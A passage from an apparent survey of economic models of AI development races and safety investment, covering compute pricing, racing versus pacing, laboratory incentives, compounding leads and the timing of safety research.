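The two models give different results because they attribute the danger to different firms. In the toy version, a careless firm causes a catastrophe only if it wins, which is unlikely when it has many rivals, so it bears little of the risk it creates. In Polborn's model, a firm that loosens its restraints further than all the others adds the full extra risk at once, however many rivals it has, while its gain in market share shrinks as the number of firms grows. Merging AI companies would therefore make the race safer if the danger comes mainly from the first company to reach AGI. If it comes from the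 most reckless company in the market, a merger that leaves two strong rivals could make the race more dangerous.

### Cheaper compute

Firms in these models cannot buy more resources. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy as much compute as they want at a given price and divide it between performance and safety. With X_p for the compute that goes into performance and X_s for the compute that goes into safety,

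performance p = B · X_p^β, and safety s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ).

Here s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance. α and β measure how quickly safety and performance rise with compute, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main case, a disaster caused by any developer ruins the prize for all of them.

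Substituting performance into the safety equation gives s proportional to X_s^α · X_p^(−θβ). Doubling both uses of compute therefore multiplies a developer's odds of safety by 2^(α−θβ). Scaling up both uses equally makes the developer safer when α > θβ and more dangerous when α < θβ. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, cheaper compute also raises safety if and only if α > θβ.

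Suppose two developers have α = β = 0.5 and lose only the prize in a disaster. A is set so that the chance of a disaster is initially 19 percent in every case, and the price of compute then falls by three quarters. Solving for the equilibrium gives the following.

| Difficulty of keeping better systems safe, θ | α − θβ | Chance of disaster before | Chance of disaster after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 19% | 15% |
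| 1 | 0 | 19% | 19% |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | 19% | 22% |

In all three cases, the developers spend roughly as much money as before and get about four times as much compute. At θ = 0.5, they cut the share of compute used for safety from 18 to 15 percent, but the amount still more than triples, which is enough to make them safer. A regulator who watched only the share would wrongly conclude that the price cut had made the developers less safe.

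A tax on chips therefore helps only if safety falls behind as systems grow, and nobody knows whether it does. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. They also computed equilibria for many sets of parameters to test their claims, which they did not prove.

Subsidising compute for a single developer has less predictable effects. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. A small subsidy may do harm, even when it goes to a somewhat more safety-conscious developer, because rivals that fall slightly behind cut corners on safety to catch up. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a short summary of the work, suggests that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better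 than unconditional subsidies.

### Racing ahead of a moving threshold

The developers in these models choose once, so they cannot slow down when a rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's dynamic model, two firms can do so, choosing speeds from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). They face a hazard above a safety threshold, which rises at a constant rate g. Because g is less than 1, a firm that always races must eventually exceed the threshold.

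Firm i earns a profit of e^(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. α is now the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. α is larger than β, so both firms' profits rise if they advance together.

Suppose that the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, and that both then advance at speed g. They never create any hazard, and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). If they discount the future at rate r, the value of pacing, measured in years of current profit, is

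∫ e^(−rt) · e^(g(α−β)t) dt = 1/[r − g(α − β)],

with the integral running from now to the indefinite future. If both race instead, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. For a constant hazard λ above the threshold, the value of racing is

1/[r − (α − β) + λ].

Pacing is worth more than racing when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth the firms would get from racing. When λ is below this cutoff, each firm prefers to race whatever the other does, so they cannot sustain a permanent agreement to pace.

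A second cutoff applies to a firm that is ahead of a rival that will never slow down. If the leader races too, its profit grows at α − β and it faces the hazard λ. If it slows to speed g at the threshold, its profit grows at only gα − β, but there is no hazard until the rival catches up. The leader does better by slowing down if λ exceeds (1 − g)α. Above this cutoff, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would slow down even if its rival never did.

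The table uses the profit and discount rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's simulations, rescaled to years: α = 0.2, β = 0.1, r = 0.3 and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are then 5 and 10 percent a year.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.35 years' profit | 4.00 | Only racing |
| 7% a year | 3.70 | 4.00 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% a year | 3.13 | 4.00 | Only pacing |

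When the hazard grows with the distance from the threshold, the effective hazard, a weighted average of the hazard's future values, replaces λ. Greater danger makes restraint easier in this model because a leader that slows down removes the danger for itself as well as for its rival. In the 2025 paper, by contrast, the risk cancels out.

Between the cutoffs, both firms would gain from pacing, but they may race because each expects the other to race. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so it grows with the damage a rival's progress does to a firm's profits. If rivals did no damage to each other, the gap would be zero and this coordination failure could not arise.

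Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive, mainly because firms that pace can then grow faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 4 and 8 percent, and the value of pacing rises from 4.00 to 4.17 years' profit. But neither firm can raise g, however much it spends, so the model leaves out the returns to safety research. If firms could pay for faster progress, they would spend too little on it, because safety knowledge is a public good.

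The firms also count only their lost profits as the cost of a disaster. In this example they would race with a hazard of 4 percent a year, or a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. A public whose lives were at stake would want them to slow down long before the hazard reached the lower cutoff.

### What makes laboratories hurry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds rivals to Gan's model of a period of rapid AI progress and separates their reasons for rushing. Each of three laboratories chooses a constant share of compute for capability research, while the safety share stays at 5 percent. Capability and safety knowledge change from month to month, but the laboratories choose only once, so none can respond to what another does.

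Gan measures the benefit of delay by the value of a month, the fall in cumulative hazard when development takes one month longer. Each laboratory slows down until this value no longer exceeds a hurdle. For a common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, the hurdle is the discount rate r. For N laboratories that choose separately, it is

N · r + κ(N − 1)π.

π is the commercial prize as a share of everything the laboratories have at stake, here one half. κ measures how much an early arrival helps to win the prize, and at the value that Gan uses, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. With three laboratories, the hurdle has these parts:

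| Reason for haste | Hazard reduction it outweighs |
|---|---|
| Discounting: later profits are worth less | 0.25% a month |
| Shared hazard: each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.50% a month |
| Contest: each laboratory wants to beat the others to the prize | 7.5% a month |
| Total | About 8.3% a month |

A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, which is 33 times the reduction a common rule would require. Under the common rule, development takes 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent instead of 75 percent.

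The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Without the contest, but with the hazard still shared, development takes 55 months and the risk is 12 percent. Removing the contest first therefore eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. If each laboratory first has to count all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent with the contest still running, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. In the milder case, where the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the average is 44 percent, so the contest is no longer the main cause.

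These shares do not measure how much real laboratories care about winning, because Gan chooses κ to make racing laboratories put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, as the scenario assumes. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of that 50 percent discounting and shared hazard do not explain. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces 50 percent. Managers might also hurry for reasons the model leaves out, such as believing that rivals are less careful or needing revenue to pay for chips.

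In Gan's model, more laboratories make the race faster, as in the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although each laboratory brings its own compute instead of dividing a fixed pool. Two laboratories put 11 percent of their compute into capability research and run a 53 percent risk, while four put in 95 percent, the model's maximum, and run an 81 percent risk. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard, the contest part of the hurdle peaks at three laboratories, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five laboratories.

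Competition also offsets part of any improvement in safety research. If each month of safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge and the laboratories kept their capability share at 50 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But because speed is now less dangerous, the laboratories raise that share to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. For larger improvements as well, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk. An estimate based on a single laboratory would therefore overstate the value of safety research.

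The same response limits how much audits can reduce risk. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit speed. If the audits raised every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the model's laboratories would put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk would be 54 percent. Adding a common rule on capability research would lower the risk to 4 percent. Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the common pace if each published all its capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and incompletely, and publishing would also help foreign rivals.

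### When a lead compounds

In Gan's contest, a head start only improves a laboratory's odds of winning a prize of fixed size. A lead may also grow by itself. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, studies when this happens between two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gap x in the quality of their AI and the gap z in how widely they use it, both in logarithms. Once any initial outside advantages have faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful and capital adjusts quickly, the gaps change according to

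dx/dt = −a · x + b · z, and dz/dt = c · x − d · z.

The terms with a and d describe catching up, which happens when the follower copies the leader's technology and the leader runs out of new places to use it. The term with b describes learning from use, in which wide deployment provides data and experience that improve the AI. The term with c reflects that better AI is easier to deploy. The rivals converge if a + d is positive and a · d is greater than b · c. Otherwise the lead typically compounds.

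When a and d are both 0.14, either gap would halve in about five years if the other were zero. With those values, if b and c are both 0.1, a · d is 0.0196 and b · c is 0.01, so the rivals converge slowly, and a lead in both quality and use takes about 17 years to halve. If b and c are both 0.2, b · c is 0.04 and the same lead doubles every 12 years. A 10 percent advantage becomes 21 percent after 12 years and 46 percent after 24. The lead compounds although each gap would close by itself, so a lasting advantage doesn't require AI that rapidly improves its own successors. Such AI would push a below zero, and the lead in quality could then grow without help from deployment.

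A shortage of chips can protect a leader in the same way. Suppose hardware limits how much AI each bloc can use, and the richer bloc spends part of its extra income on more hardware. If the follower catches up at the same rate in technology and hardware, and b is 0.1, the lead compounds when a 10 percent income advantage adds more than about 0.8 percentage points a year to the growth of the hardware lead. Below that, the follower catches up. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower's intervention works much better while the gap is small, and it seldom stops a lead that comes from AI improving itself.

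Sytsma assumes that AI does what its owners want, so the model covers who leads but not the chance of catastrophe. Combining it with the race models suggests that compounding is most dangerous early on, when nobody is far ahead and the prospect of a permanent lead makes arriving first more decisive. In Gan's model, doubling κ pushes racing laboratories to the maximum research share and an 81 percent risk. Once rivals cannot catch the leader, it has room to be careful, like the heavily subsidised developer in the work of Jensen and colleagues. It might not use that freedom for safety, and a single developer with a permanent lead would bring political dangers that none of these models includes.

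### Threats, catching up and watching rivals

Rivals give a careful developer little help when they have no way to respond. If one of Gan's three laboratories cuts its capability share to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and the reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to safety. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is large relative to what each laboratory keeps in any case, and by speeding up if it is small.

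Repeated decisions make threats possible. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can agree to pace until either one races, and then to race forever. The threat is credible as long as the hazard stays below the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that races. It sustains pacing exactly when both firms value pacing at least as much as a mutual race. In the numerical example, the threat works at 7 percent a year but not at 3, where the firms prefer a mutual race. Cooperation does not always make the world safer, because sufficiently patient firms can profit more by taking turns racing above the threshold than by both staying on it.

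A leader can also wait for its rival, but this is worthwhile only if the rival will stop racing once it catches up. In one simulation, a firm on the threshold with the equivalent of a one-year head start can slow down for two years to let its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with 3.40 years' profit, compared with 3.45 if it had never slowed down. This small loss is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

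Waiting becomes less attractive once the firms have passed the threshold, because they forgo growth while the existing danger continues. With a constant hazard of 9 percent a year, two evenly matched firms will pause for safety to catch up if this takes no more than about 15 months, and otherwise keep racing. They may therefore reject an agreement after another year or two of racing that both would accept today.

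Threats also depend on seeing what rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh let a firm develop models internally for a time L before it deploys them and its rival finds out. A firm that secretly races during L builds up a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival races from then on. In the same example, the formulas for a constant hazard imply that firms can sustain a promise to pace with a lag of up to 11 months if the hazard is 6 percent a year, two years if it is 7 percent and six years if it is 9 percent. At 10 percent or more, they can sustain it with any lag, because the danger alone deters a secret race. Outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by reporting on internal models, and so make agreements possible at lower hazards.

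Information has the opposite effect in the one-shot race of Armstrong and colleagues. With two teams, μ = 2 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows its own and 42 percent if everyone knows everything. Teams that know they are evenly matched cut safety to get ahead, and there is no later round to give them a reason to hold back. Openness about capability therefore helps when rivals can respond to a violation, but may do harm when a single decision settles the race. Compounding leads would make the repeated game more like the one-shot race, because a secret head start would keep growing after rivals discovered it. Rivals would therefore have to detect it sooner than they would the constant lead in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

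## Whether static models misstate the value of early safety work

When a lead compounds, an early month of capability work is worth more than a late one. One might expect the same of safety work, and suspect that static models hide it because they contain no dates. The charge against them rests on four premises:

1. In a static model, safety work counts only for the risk it removes in the period when people do it.
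2. Safety knowledge persists, so the same work also lowers risk in later periods.
3. Existing safety knowledge makes later safety research more productive.
4. Most of the danger still lies ahead.

If all four hold, static models undervalue early work, possibly by a large factor. Whether early work is better than late work also depends on how fast safety knowledge goes out of date and on whether the same effort would achieve more later.

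### One project at different dates

Suppose a technology passes through three stages with cumulative hazards of 0.05, 0.25 and 1.09. The numbers are invented, but their sum of 1.39 is close to that in Gan's full-speed scenario and gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A research project adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the stock of safety knowledge S, which cuts the hazard by 10 percent in the stage when the project takes place. Its total effect depends on what happens to that 0.105 in later stages.

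| When people do the work, and what happens to its protection | Hazard removed | Fall in probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one, protects only in that stage | 0.005 | 0.1 points |
| Stage one, protection persists | 0.139 | 3.7 points |
| Stage one, addition to S grows by half each stage | 0.27 | 7.8 points |
| Stage one, addition to S halves each stage | 0.046 | 1.2 points |
| Stage three | 0.109 | 2.9 points |
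| Stage three, safety productivity has doubled | 0.207 | 5.7 points |

In the third row, the addition to S grows from 0.105 to 0.158 and then 0.237, so the project cuts the hazard by 10, 14.6 and 21.1 percent in the three stages. In the fourth row, the addition shrinks from 0.105 to 0.053 and then 0.026, so the cuts are 10, 5.1 and 2.6 percent. Doubled productivity in stage three cuts the hazard by 19 percent instead of 20, because the second 10 percent cut applies to the hazard that remains after the first.

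An analyst who used a separate static model for each stage would value the project at 0.005 in stage one and 0.109 in stage three, and would recommend waiting. If the protection persists, the stage-one estimate is too low by a factor of 28, and the recommendation is wrong. If the protection halves each stage, the estimate is still too low, by a factor of nine, but the recommendation is right.

An analyst who put all three stages into one long period would make different mistakes. They would calculate that the project removes 10 percent of 1.39, or 0.139, whatever its date. That is three times the correct figure for early work that fades and about half the correct figure for early work that compounds. For work in stage three, it is too high if productivity is ordinary and too low if productivity has doubled. Static models can therefore err in either direction, depending partly on how much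 time the single period covers.

### What a single long period already contains

Defenders of static models can point out that the best-known ones don't work stage by stage. In Jones's model of AI safety spending, risk depends on total spending over the whole period, and the danger comes at the end. Spending of x multiplies the removable part of the risk by e^(−ax). If the period lasts ten years and x is the sum of yearly amounts, then

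e^(−a(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀)) = e^(−ax₁) · e^(−ax₂) · … · e^(−ax₁₀).

Each year's spending therefore cuts the removable risk left by the other years' spending. This is the same as multiplying a hazard by e^(−S), where S is *a* times total spending. The static model already contains a stock of safety that accumulates without fading or compounding.

A static model leaves out timing, which causes no error if all the danger comes after all the spending and safety productivity never changes. If some of the danger arrives earlier, late spending misses it. When knowledge persists, the project in the example removes 0.139, 0.134 or 0.109, depending on the stage at which it is done. The static model treats the stages as one long period and gives 0.139 for all three, which overstates the project's value by at most 28 percent. The effectiveness of safety spending is far more uncertain than that, so timing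 is not the model's main weakness for deciding how much to spend in total.

The objection to static models is stronger when it concerns benefits after the modeled period. Suppose a second decade brings the same danger as the first, and the knowledge gained in the first decade still applies. Research in the first decade then removes roughly twice as much hazard as a one-decade model shows, while monitoring, which stops when its funding stops, removes only the amount shown. The model therefore undervalues research relative to monitoring, even if it is right about the first decade.

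Static race models also leave out research whose results would protect later systems, including those of rivals. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a developer's care makes its own system safer when that system arrives, which describes testing before release quite well.

A dynamic model can have the same problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model follows society for centuries, but in it safety effort provides protection only at the time it is made, as the first premise says of static models. That assumption is right for bans and for services such as pandemic detection, but wrong for research.

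Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize static models for treating stagnation as perfectly safe, which points to an error in the other direction. A model in which waiting is safe includes what people learn during a pause but omits the danger of existing technology, so it overstates the value of pausing for safety research. In Gan's scenario, this error would be trivial at the start and serious by month 16.

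### How well old methods protect new systems

The second premise, that safety knowledge persists, is an assumption in most models rather than a finding. Gan relaxes it by adding a term to the equation for safety knowledge:

dS/dt = σ(F) · y(s) − d · (dF/dt) · S.

The new term makes knowledge fade as capability F advances, at a rate set by d. Nothing fades during a pause, because methods go out of date when systems change, not just because time passes. If capability rises by ΔF, the fraction e^(−d·ΔF) of the old knowledge remains useful. With d = ln 2, half survives the whole period, and about 84 percent survives the first quarter of the capability range.

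In Gan's scenario, fading by itself hardly changes the best date for a one-year pause, and safety productivity that triples over the period doesn't change it at all. Together, they move the best start from the beginning to month 9.2. A pause starting then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 27 percent, while an immediate pause lowers it to 30 percent.

The two effects multiply. By month 9.2, capability has covered only about 18 percent of its range. Gan's formulas imply that safety research is then 22 percent more productive than at the start, and that 14 percent more of what researchers learn will survive until any later level of capability. A month of research therefore gives later systems about 39 percent more protection. The laboratory gives up little by waiting, because little hazard has accumulated by then. But choosing the best date instead of the first one gains only three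 percentage points, compared with the 45 that the immediate pause achieves.

A limit on monthly hazard can change the best date for a pause more than either effect. Suppose a regulator caps the hazard rate at 0.15 a month under these same two assumptions. Only a pause that begins between months 13.5 and 15.8 complies. An earlier pause leaves the final systems with too little protection, because the research is less productive and more of it fades, and a later one begins after the hazard has already exceeded the cap. The best compliant date, month 13.5, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 43 percentage points, about five fewer than a pause at month 9.2, so the cap forces the laboratory to pause later than would be best for total risk.

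Nobody has measured d. One could start by testing how well safety methods developed on older AI models work on newer ones. Such tests would not settle how well the methods would work on systems far more capable than today's, which account for most of the hazard in these economic models.

### Two reasons for faster safety research

A safety team may well learn more per month in its third year than in its first. This may be because it can build on its own earlier tools, tests and results. In that case safety knowledge compounds and early work contributes to later discoveries, which is a reason to start early. The speedup may instead come from better AI systems, which give the team better subjects to study and let it automate more of its research. If so, the team would have been just as fast in year three had it done less in year one, and the speedup is a reason to wait. Both explanations are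 consistent with the same rise in output.

Whether early or late work protects the final systems better depends on two growth rates. The first, c, is the rate at which the protection from a piece of work grows because the work helps later researchers. The second, g, is the rate at which safety productivity rises for all other reasons. A project that adds 1 to S today will account for e^(cτ) of S after a time τ, while the same effort at that later date adds e^(gτ). Later work therefore protects the final systems better if g is greater than c. In the three-stage example, early protection grows by half twice, a factor of 2.25, while productivity doubles, so the early project removes 0.230 of the hazard in stage three and the late one removes 0.207.

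The evidence for a large c is thin. *Compounding Resource X*, a forum essay about how a small field might solve a very hard problem, says that knowledge "compounds a little bit, but not very fast," because results can help with related questions but people soon have too much information to find all the useful connections. The essay expects more from improvements in how researchers think and train one another, and from institutions that help people act together, though it warns that neither compounds automatically. This is one writer's judgment after a few hours' thought, and it concerns knowledge in general. It fits the usual practice of leaving the existing stock of safety knowledge out of the equation for producing more. Aschenbrenner's growth model is an exception, since its safety ideas can help produce new ones.

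Compounding also requires later research. If all safety funding ended after stage one, the project in the example would have nothing to speed up, and it would remove 0.139 instead of 0.27. Later researchers produce the remaining protection with the early project's help. A funder who credits that protection to the early project and also counts the later projects at full value counts it twice.

### When most of the danger comes last

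The fourth premise seems to give the strongest reason for early work, because work that persists is more valuable when the danger comes late. In the example, 96 percent of what the persistent early project achieves comes after stage one, so an analyst who looks only at stage one misses it.

But when the danger comes late, waiting also gives up less protection. The early project removes 10 percent of each of the three hazards, and the stage-three project removes 10 percent of only the last, so the early project's advantage is 10 percent of the first two hazards, or 0.03. The late project removes more hazard if safety productivity rises by more than about 30 percent between stages one and three. It also removes more if productivity stays the same but early knowledge loses more than about 14 percent of its protection at each stage.

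If the hazards are reversed, so that stage one carries 1.09 and stage three carries 0.05, early work still removes 0.139, but the same work removes only 0.005 if it is delayed until stage three. An analyst who looks at one stage at a time would value the early project at 0.109, an error of only about a fifth, and would correctly recommend doing it at once. The stage-by-stage method is therefore nearly right when delay would lose almost all of the benefit, and it misstates the value of early work most when timing matters least.

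Danger that arises late is thus a good reason to do safety research before the dangerous stage, but not necessarily long before it. Starting early needs a further reason, such as compounding, limits on how fast people can learn, or uncertainty about when the dangerous stage will begin.

### The value of a unit of safety knowledge

All these cases follow from one rule. Let h(u) be the hazard rate at a later date u, and let R(t,u) be the protection that one unit of knowledge from date t still provides at date u. R is 1 if knowledge simply persists, less than 1 if it fades and more than 1 if it compounds. A small addition of size z at date t multiplies the later hazard rate by e^(−z·R(t,u)), which is approximately 1 − z·R(t,u). The hazard it removes at date u is therefore z · R(t,u) · h(u). Adding this up until the end of the dangerous period, T, and dividing by z gives

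A(t) = ∫ R(t,u) · h(u) du, from t to T.

When knowledge simply persists, A(t) is the hazard still ahead.

Removing hazard at date u helps only if civilisation survives until then, and what it saves is the value of being alive at that date. Let P(t,u) be the probability of surviving from t to u, and V(u) the value of survival at u. The value of one more unit of knowledge at date t is then

∫ P(t,u) · R(t,u) · h(u) · V(u) du, from t to T.

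The value of safety knowledge today is the sum of the hazard it removes in each later period, weighted by how much of the knowledge persists, the chance of reaching that period, and what is at stake. Someone who discounts the future would also multiply each term by a discount factor.

If the only goal is to survive until T, V(u) is P(u,T), the chance of surviving the rest of the period. Because P(t,u) · P(u,T) equals P(t,T), the value of a unit simplifies to P(t,T) · A(t). In the three-stage example, P is 0.249 and A is 1.39 at the start. A project that adds 0.105 should raise the chance of survival by 0.249 × 1.39 × 0.105, or about 3.6 percentage points. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and the exact figure is 3.7.

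The survival weight matters to anyone who saves money for later projects. A project in stage three raises the chance of survival by 3.9 points for people who have reached that stage. Viewed from the start, there is a 26 percent chance that a catastrophe will come first and make the savings useless, so the project raises the chance of survival by only 2.9 points.

The same formula shows when a small project should wait. Suppose safety productivity grows at rate g, knowledge fades at rate f and compounds at rate c. As the project moves to a later date, its value grows at the rate

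g + f − c − h(t)/A(t).

Productivity growth favours waiting, and so does fading, because newer knowledge has less time to go out of date. Compounding favours an early start, as does the last term, the share of the remaining hazard that passes while people wait. A one-period model omits all four terms, so it cannot be used to decide when to do safety work.

In Gan's full-speed scenario, h/A is only about 0.3 percent a month at the start, so postponing a small project by three months loses about 1 percent of its value if nothing else changes. By month 15.9, h/A is about 17 percent a month, and productivity would have to grow very fast to justify waiting. The cost of the work also matters, and Gan favours early safety compute partly because its cost to customers rises.

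The rule covers small projects, but the best time to start a large programme can be different. If safety productivity triples as capability rises, it grows by about 1.4 percent a month at the start of Gan's scenario, so a small project would gain from waiting. But a year-long pause with all research compute devoted to safety should begin immediately. Even at the initial productivity, the pause removes most of the later hazard, so more productive research would add little, and each month of delay adds hazard that the pause comes too late to reduce.

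### What to do early and what to leave for later

The debate about timing predates most of these models. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), written for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the best date depends on the kind of work. One reason to delay research on a specific danger is what Ord calls nearsightedness. A person who spends ten years on it may find that they chose the wrong danger or approach, that others would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools would have made the work easy.

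Other kinds of work are better done early. Changing the direction of a growing field is easier before people have committed heavily to the wrong one. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come sooner. The effects of work that brings in more people or money can grow, and Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He found it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as later work. These figures are guesses, but they illustrate how much the value of an hour of early safety work could depend on the kind of work. In the terms used above, Ord expected a high g for specific research and a high c for building the field.

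Ord was also writing about dangers that seemed decades away. The essay cites a survey in which the median date for a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040 among experts and 2050 among leading AI researchers. Laboratories now plan for scenarios in which much less time remains. With a shorter wait, there is less chance of learning that research was misdirected, and a movement has less time to grow. Both changes favour specific research now, as does researchers' ability to study capable systems directly.

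Some research has to be done in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so adding researchers late can't replace an early start. Ord was unsure about this consideration and noted that examples from business suggest a delay of a couple of years at most. That is short compared with the decades Ord had in mind but longer than the 18 months of Gan's whole scenario, so the consideration has become more important.

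Readers of the essay disagreed with the neat division between research and building a field. One argued that interesting research is what attracts researchers, and that a movement which only discusses research will attract people who like discussion. Ord had made a similar exception for early research that gives a field credibility. Another reader suggested that early researchers do a larger share of the total work in a growing field. The reply was that they also take the easiest discoveries and leave the harder ones, so the advantage cancels out unless past work itself makes the field grow, which is again a form of compounding.

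Uncertainty about when a danger will arrive favours early work even without compounding. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that, all else being equal, people should prefer earlier work and work on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when each risk will arrive. Suppose a danger has a one-in-four chance of arriving in five years and otherwise arrives in fifteen. Research in year ten is useless in the first case, so it has to be a third more productive than research today to have the same expected value. A model that assumes a known arrival date, whether static or dynamic, leaves out this advantage of early work.

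In 2022 two researchers combined many of these considerations in a spending plan for a single funder of AI safety. Money that the funder keeps earns interest, and money that it spends buys research or influence over AI developers. The stock of research, R, follows

dR/dt = x^η · R^α − 0.03 · R,

where x is yearly spending on research. The researchers set η at 0.3, so doubling the spending speeds up research by 23 percent, and they set α at 0 because they didn't know whether existing research makes new research easier or harder. The last term makes 3 percent of the stock go out of date each year. The chance of a good outcome rises along an S-shaped curve as research and influence accumulate, and the plan weighs each possible arrival date of advanced AI by its probability.

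Under the best plan, the funder usually spent 5 to 35 percent of its capital a year, while the researchers estimated that actual funders spent at most 3 percent. The plan performed about 5 to 15 percent better than spending only the interest. The best rate of spending rose when research compounded (α = 0.5). It also rose when research became harder as it advanced (α = −0.5), a surprising result that the researchers left for later work.

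Philip Trammell, the economist who wrote the growth model with Aschenbrenner, thought the approach was largely on the right track for a funder who controls the whole safety budget. But he judged the mistakes in this version large enough to make its numbers unreliable. This version includes an optional "fire alarm", a warning shortly before advanced AI arrives, after which the funder spends its savings quickly. One mistake was that the relative value of spending before and after the alarm depended on the unit in which money was measured.

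For example, suppose that spending x has an effect of x^0.3 before the alarm and x^0.05 after it. For a billion dollars, early spending is then 178 times as effective as late spending if x is in dollars, 5.6 times as effective if x is in millions, and equally effective if x is in billions. The choice of unit should not change this comparison. The researchers answered that the error did not affect their main results, which assumed no spending after the alarm. They planned to use the same exponent before and after the alarm, with a separate multiplier for the change in effectiveness, which would solve the problem. They had not yet checked the other errors Trammell listed.

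Trammell also objected that a funder who controls only part of the budget has to predict how others will respond, which turns the plan into a game. The researchers thought that people who fund AI safety share a goal and act enough like a single funder, and that their work does little to change how much laboratories spend. They thought that leaving out research by outsiders was a bigger weakness, especially if advanced AI is a long way off. The broad advice to spend faster may still be right, but the percentages are a poor basis for a budget.

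### What the main models hold fixed

Models can leave out more than timing, so the table compares the main ones by what they hold fixed, how they treat safety and how much of the economy can respond. The race models are partial equilibrium models because developers respond to one another while wages and most other prices stay fixed. No model in the table combines compounding safety knowledge, rivals who respond and wages that adjust.

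| Model | What it holds fixed | Does safety accumulate or compound? | Partial or general equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, one-period spending | Income, pace of AI, effectiveness of spending | Accumulates within the period, then nothing carries over | Partial, one decision-maker |
| Growiec and Prettner | Growth rates and risks | No safety work in the model | Partial, one planner |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Number of teams, range of capabilities | Neither | Partial, teams respond to one another |
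| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms' budgets | Neither | Partial, firms respond to one another |
| Jensen and colleagues | Price of compute | Neither | Partial, developers respond to one another |
| Aschenbrenner, original growth model | Population growth, hazard formula | Accumulates, and compounds if old ideas help produce new ones | General in scope, but one planner decides |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Path of technology, hazard formula | Neither, protection ends with the sacrifice | Partial, one planner |
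| Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues | Number of scientists | Clean technology compounds, no safety research as such | General |
| Gan, one laboratory | Growth of compute, hazard at each capability level, rival's deadline | Accumulates, and fades in some versions | Partial |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Growth of compute, safety share | Accumulates | Partial, laboratories choose once |
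| Fudenberg and Koh | Growth of the safety threshold | Safety rises steadily, whatever the firms do | Partial, firms respond at any time |
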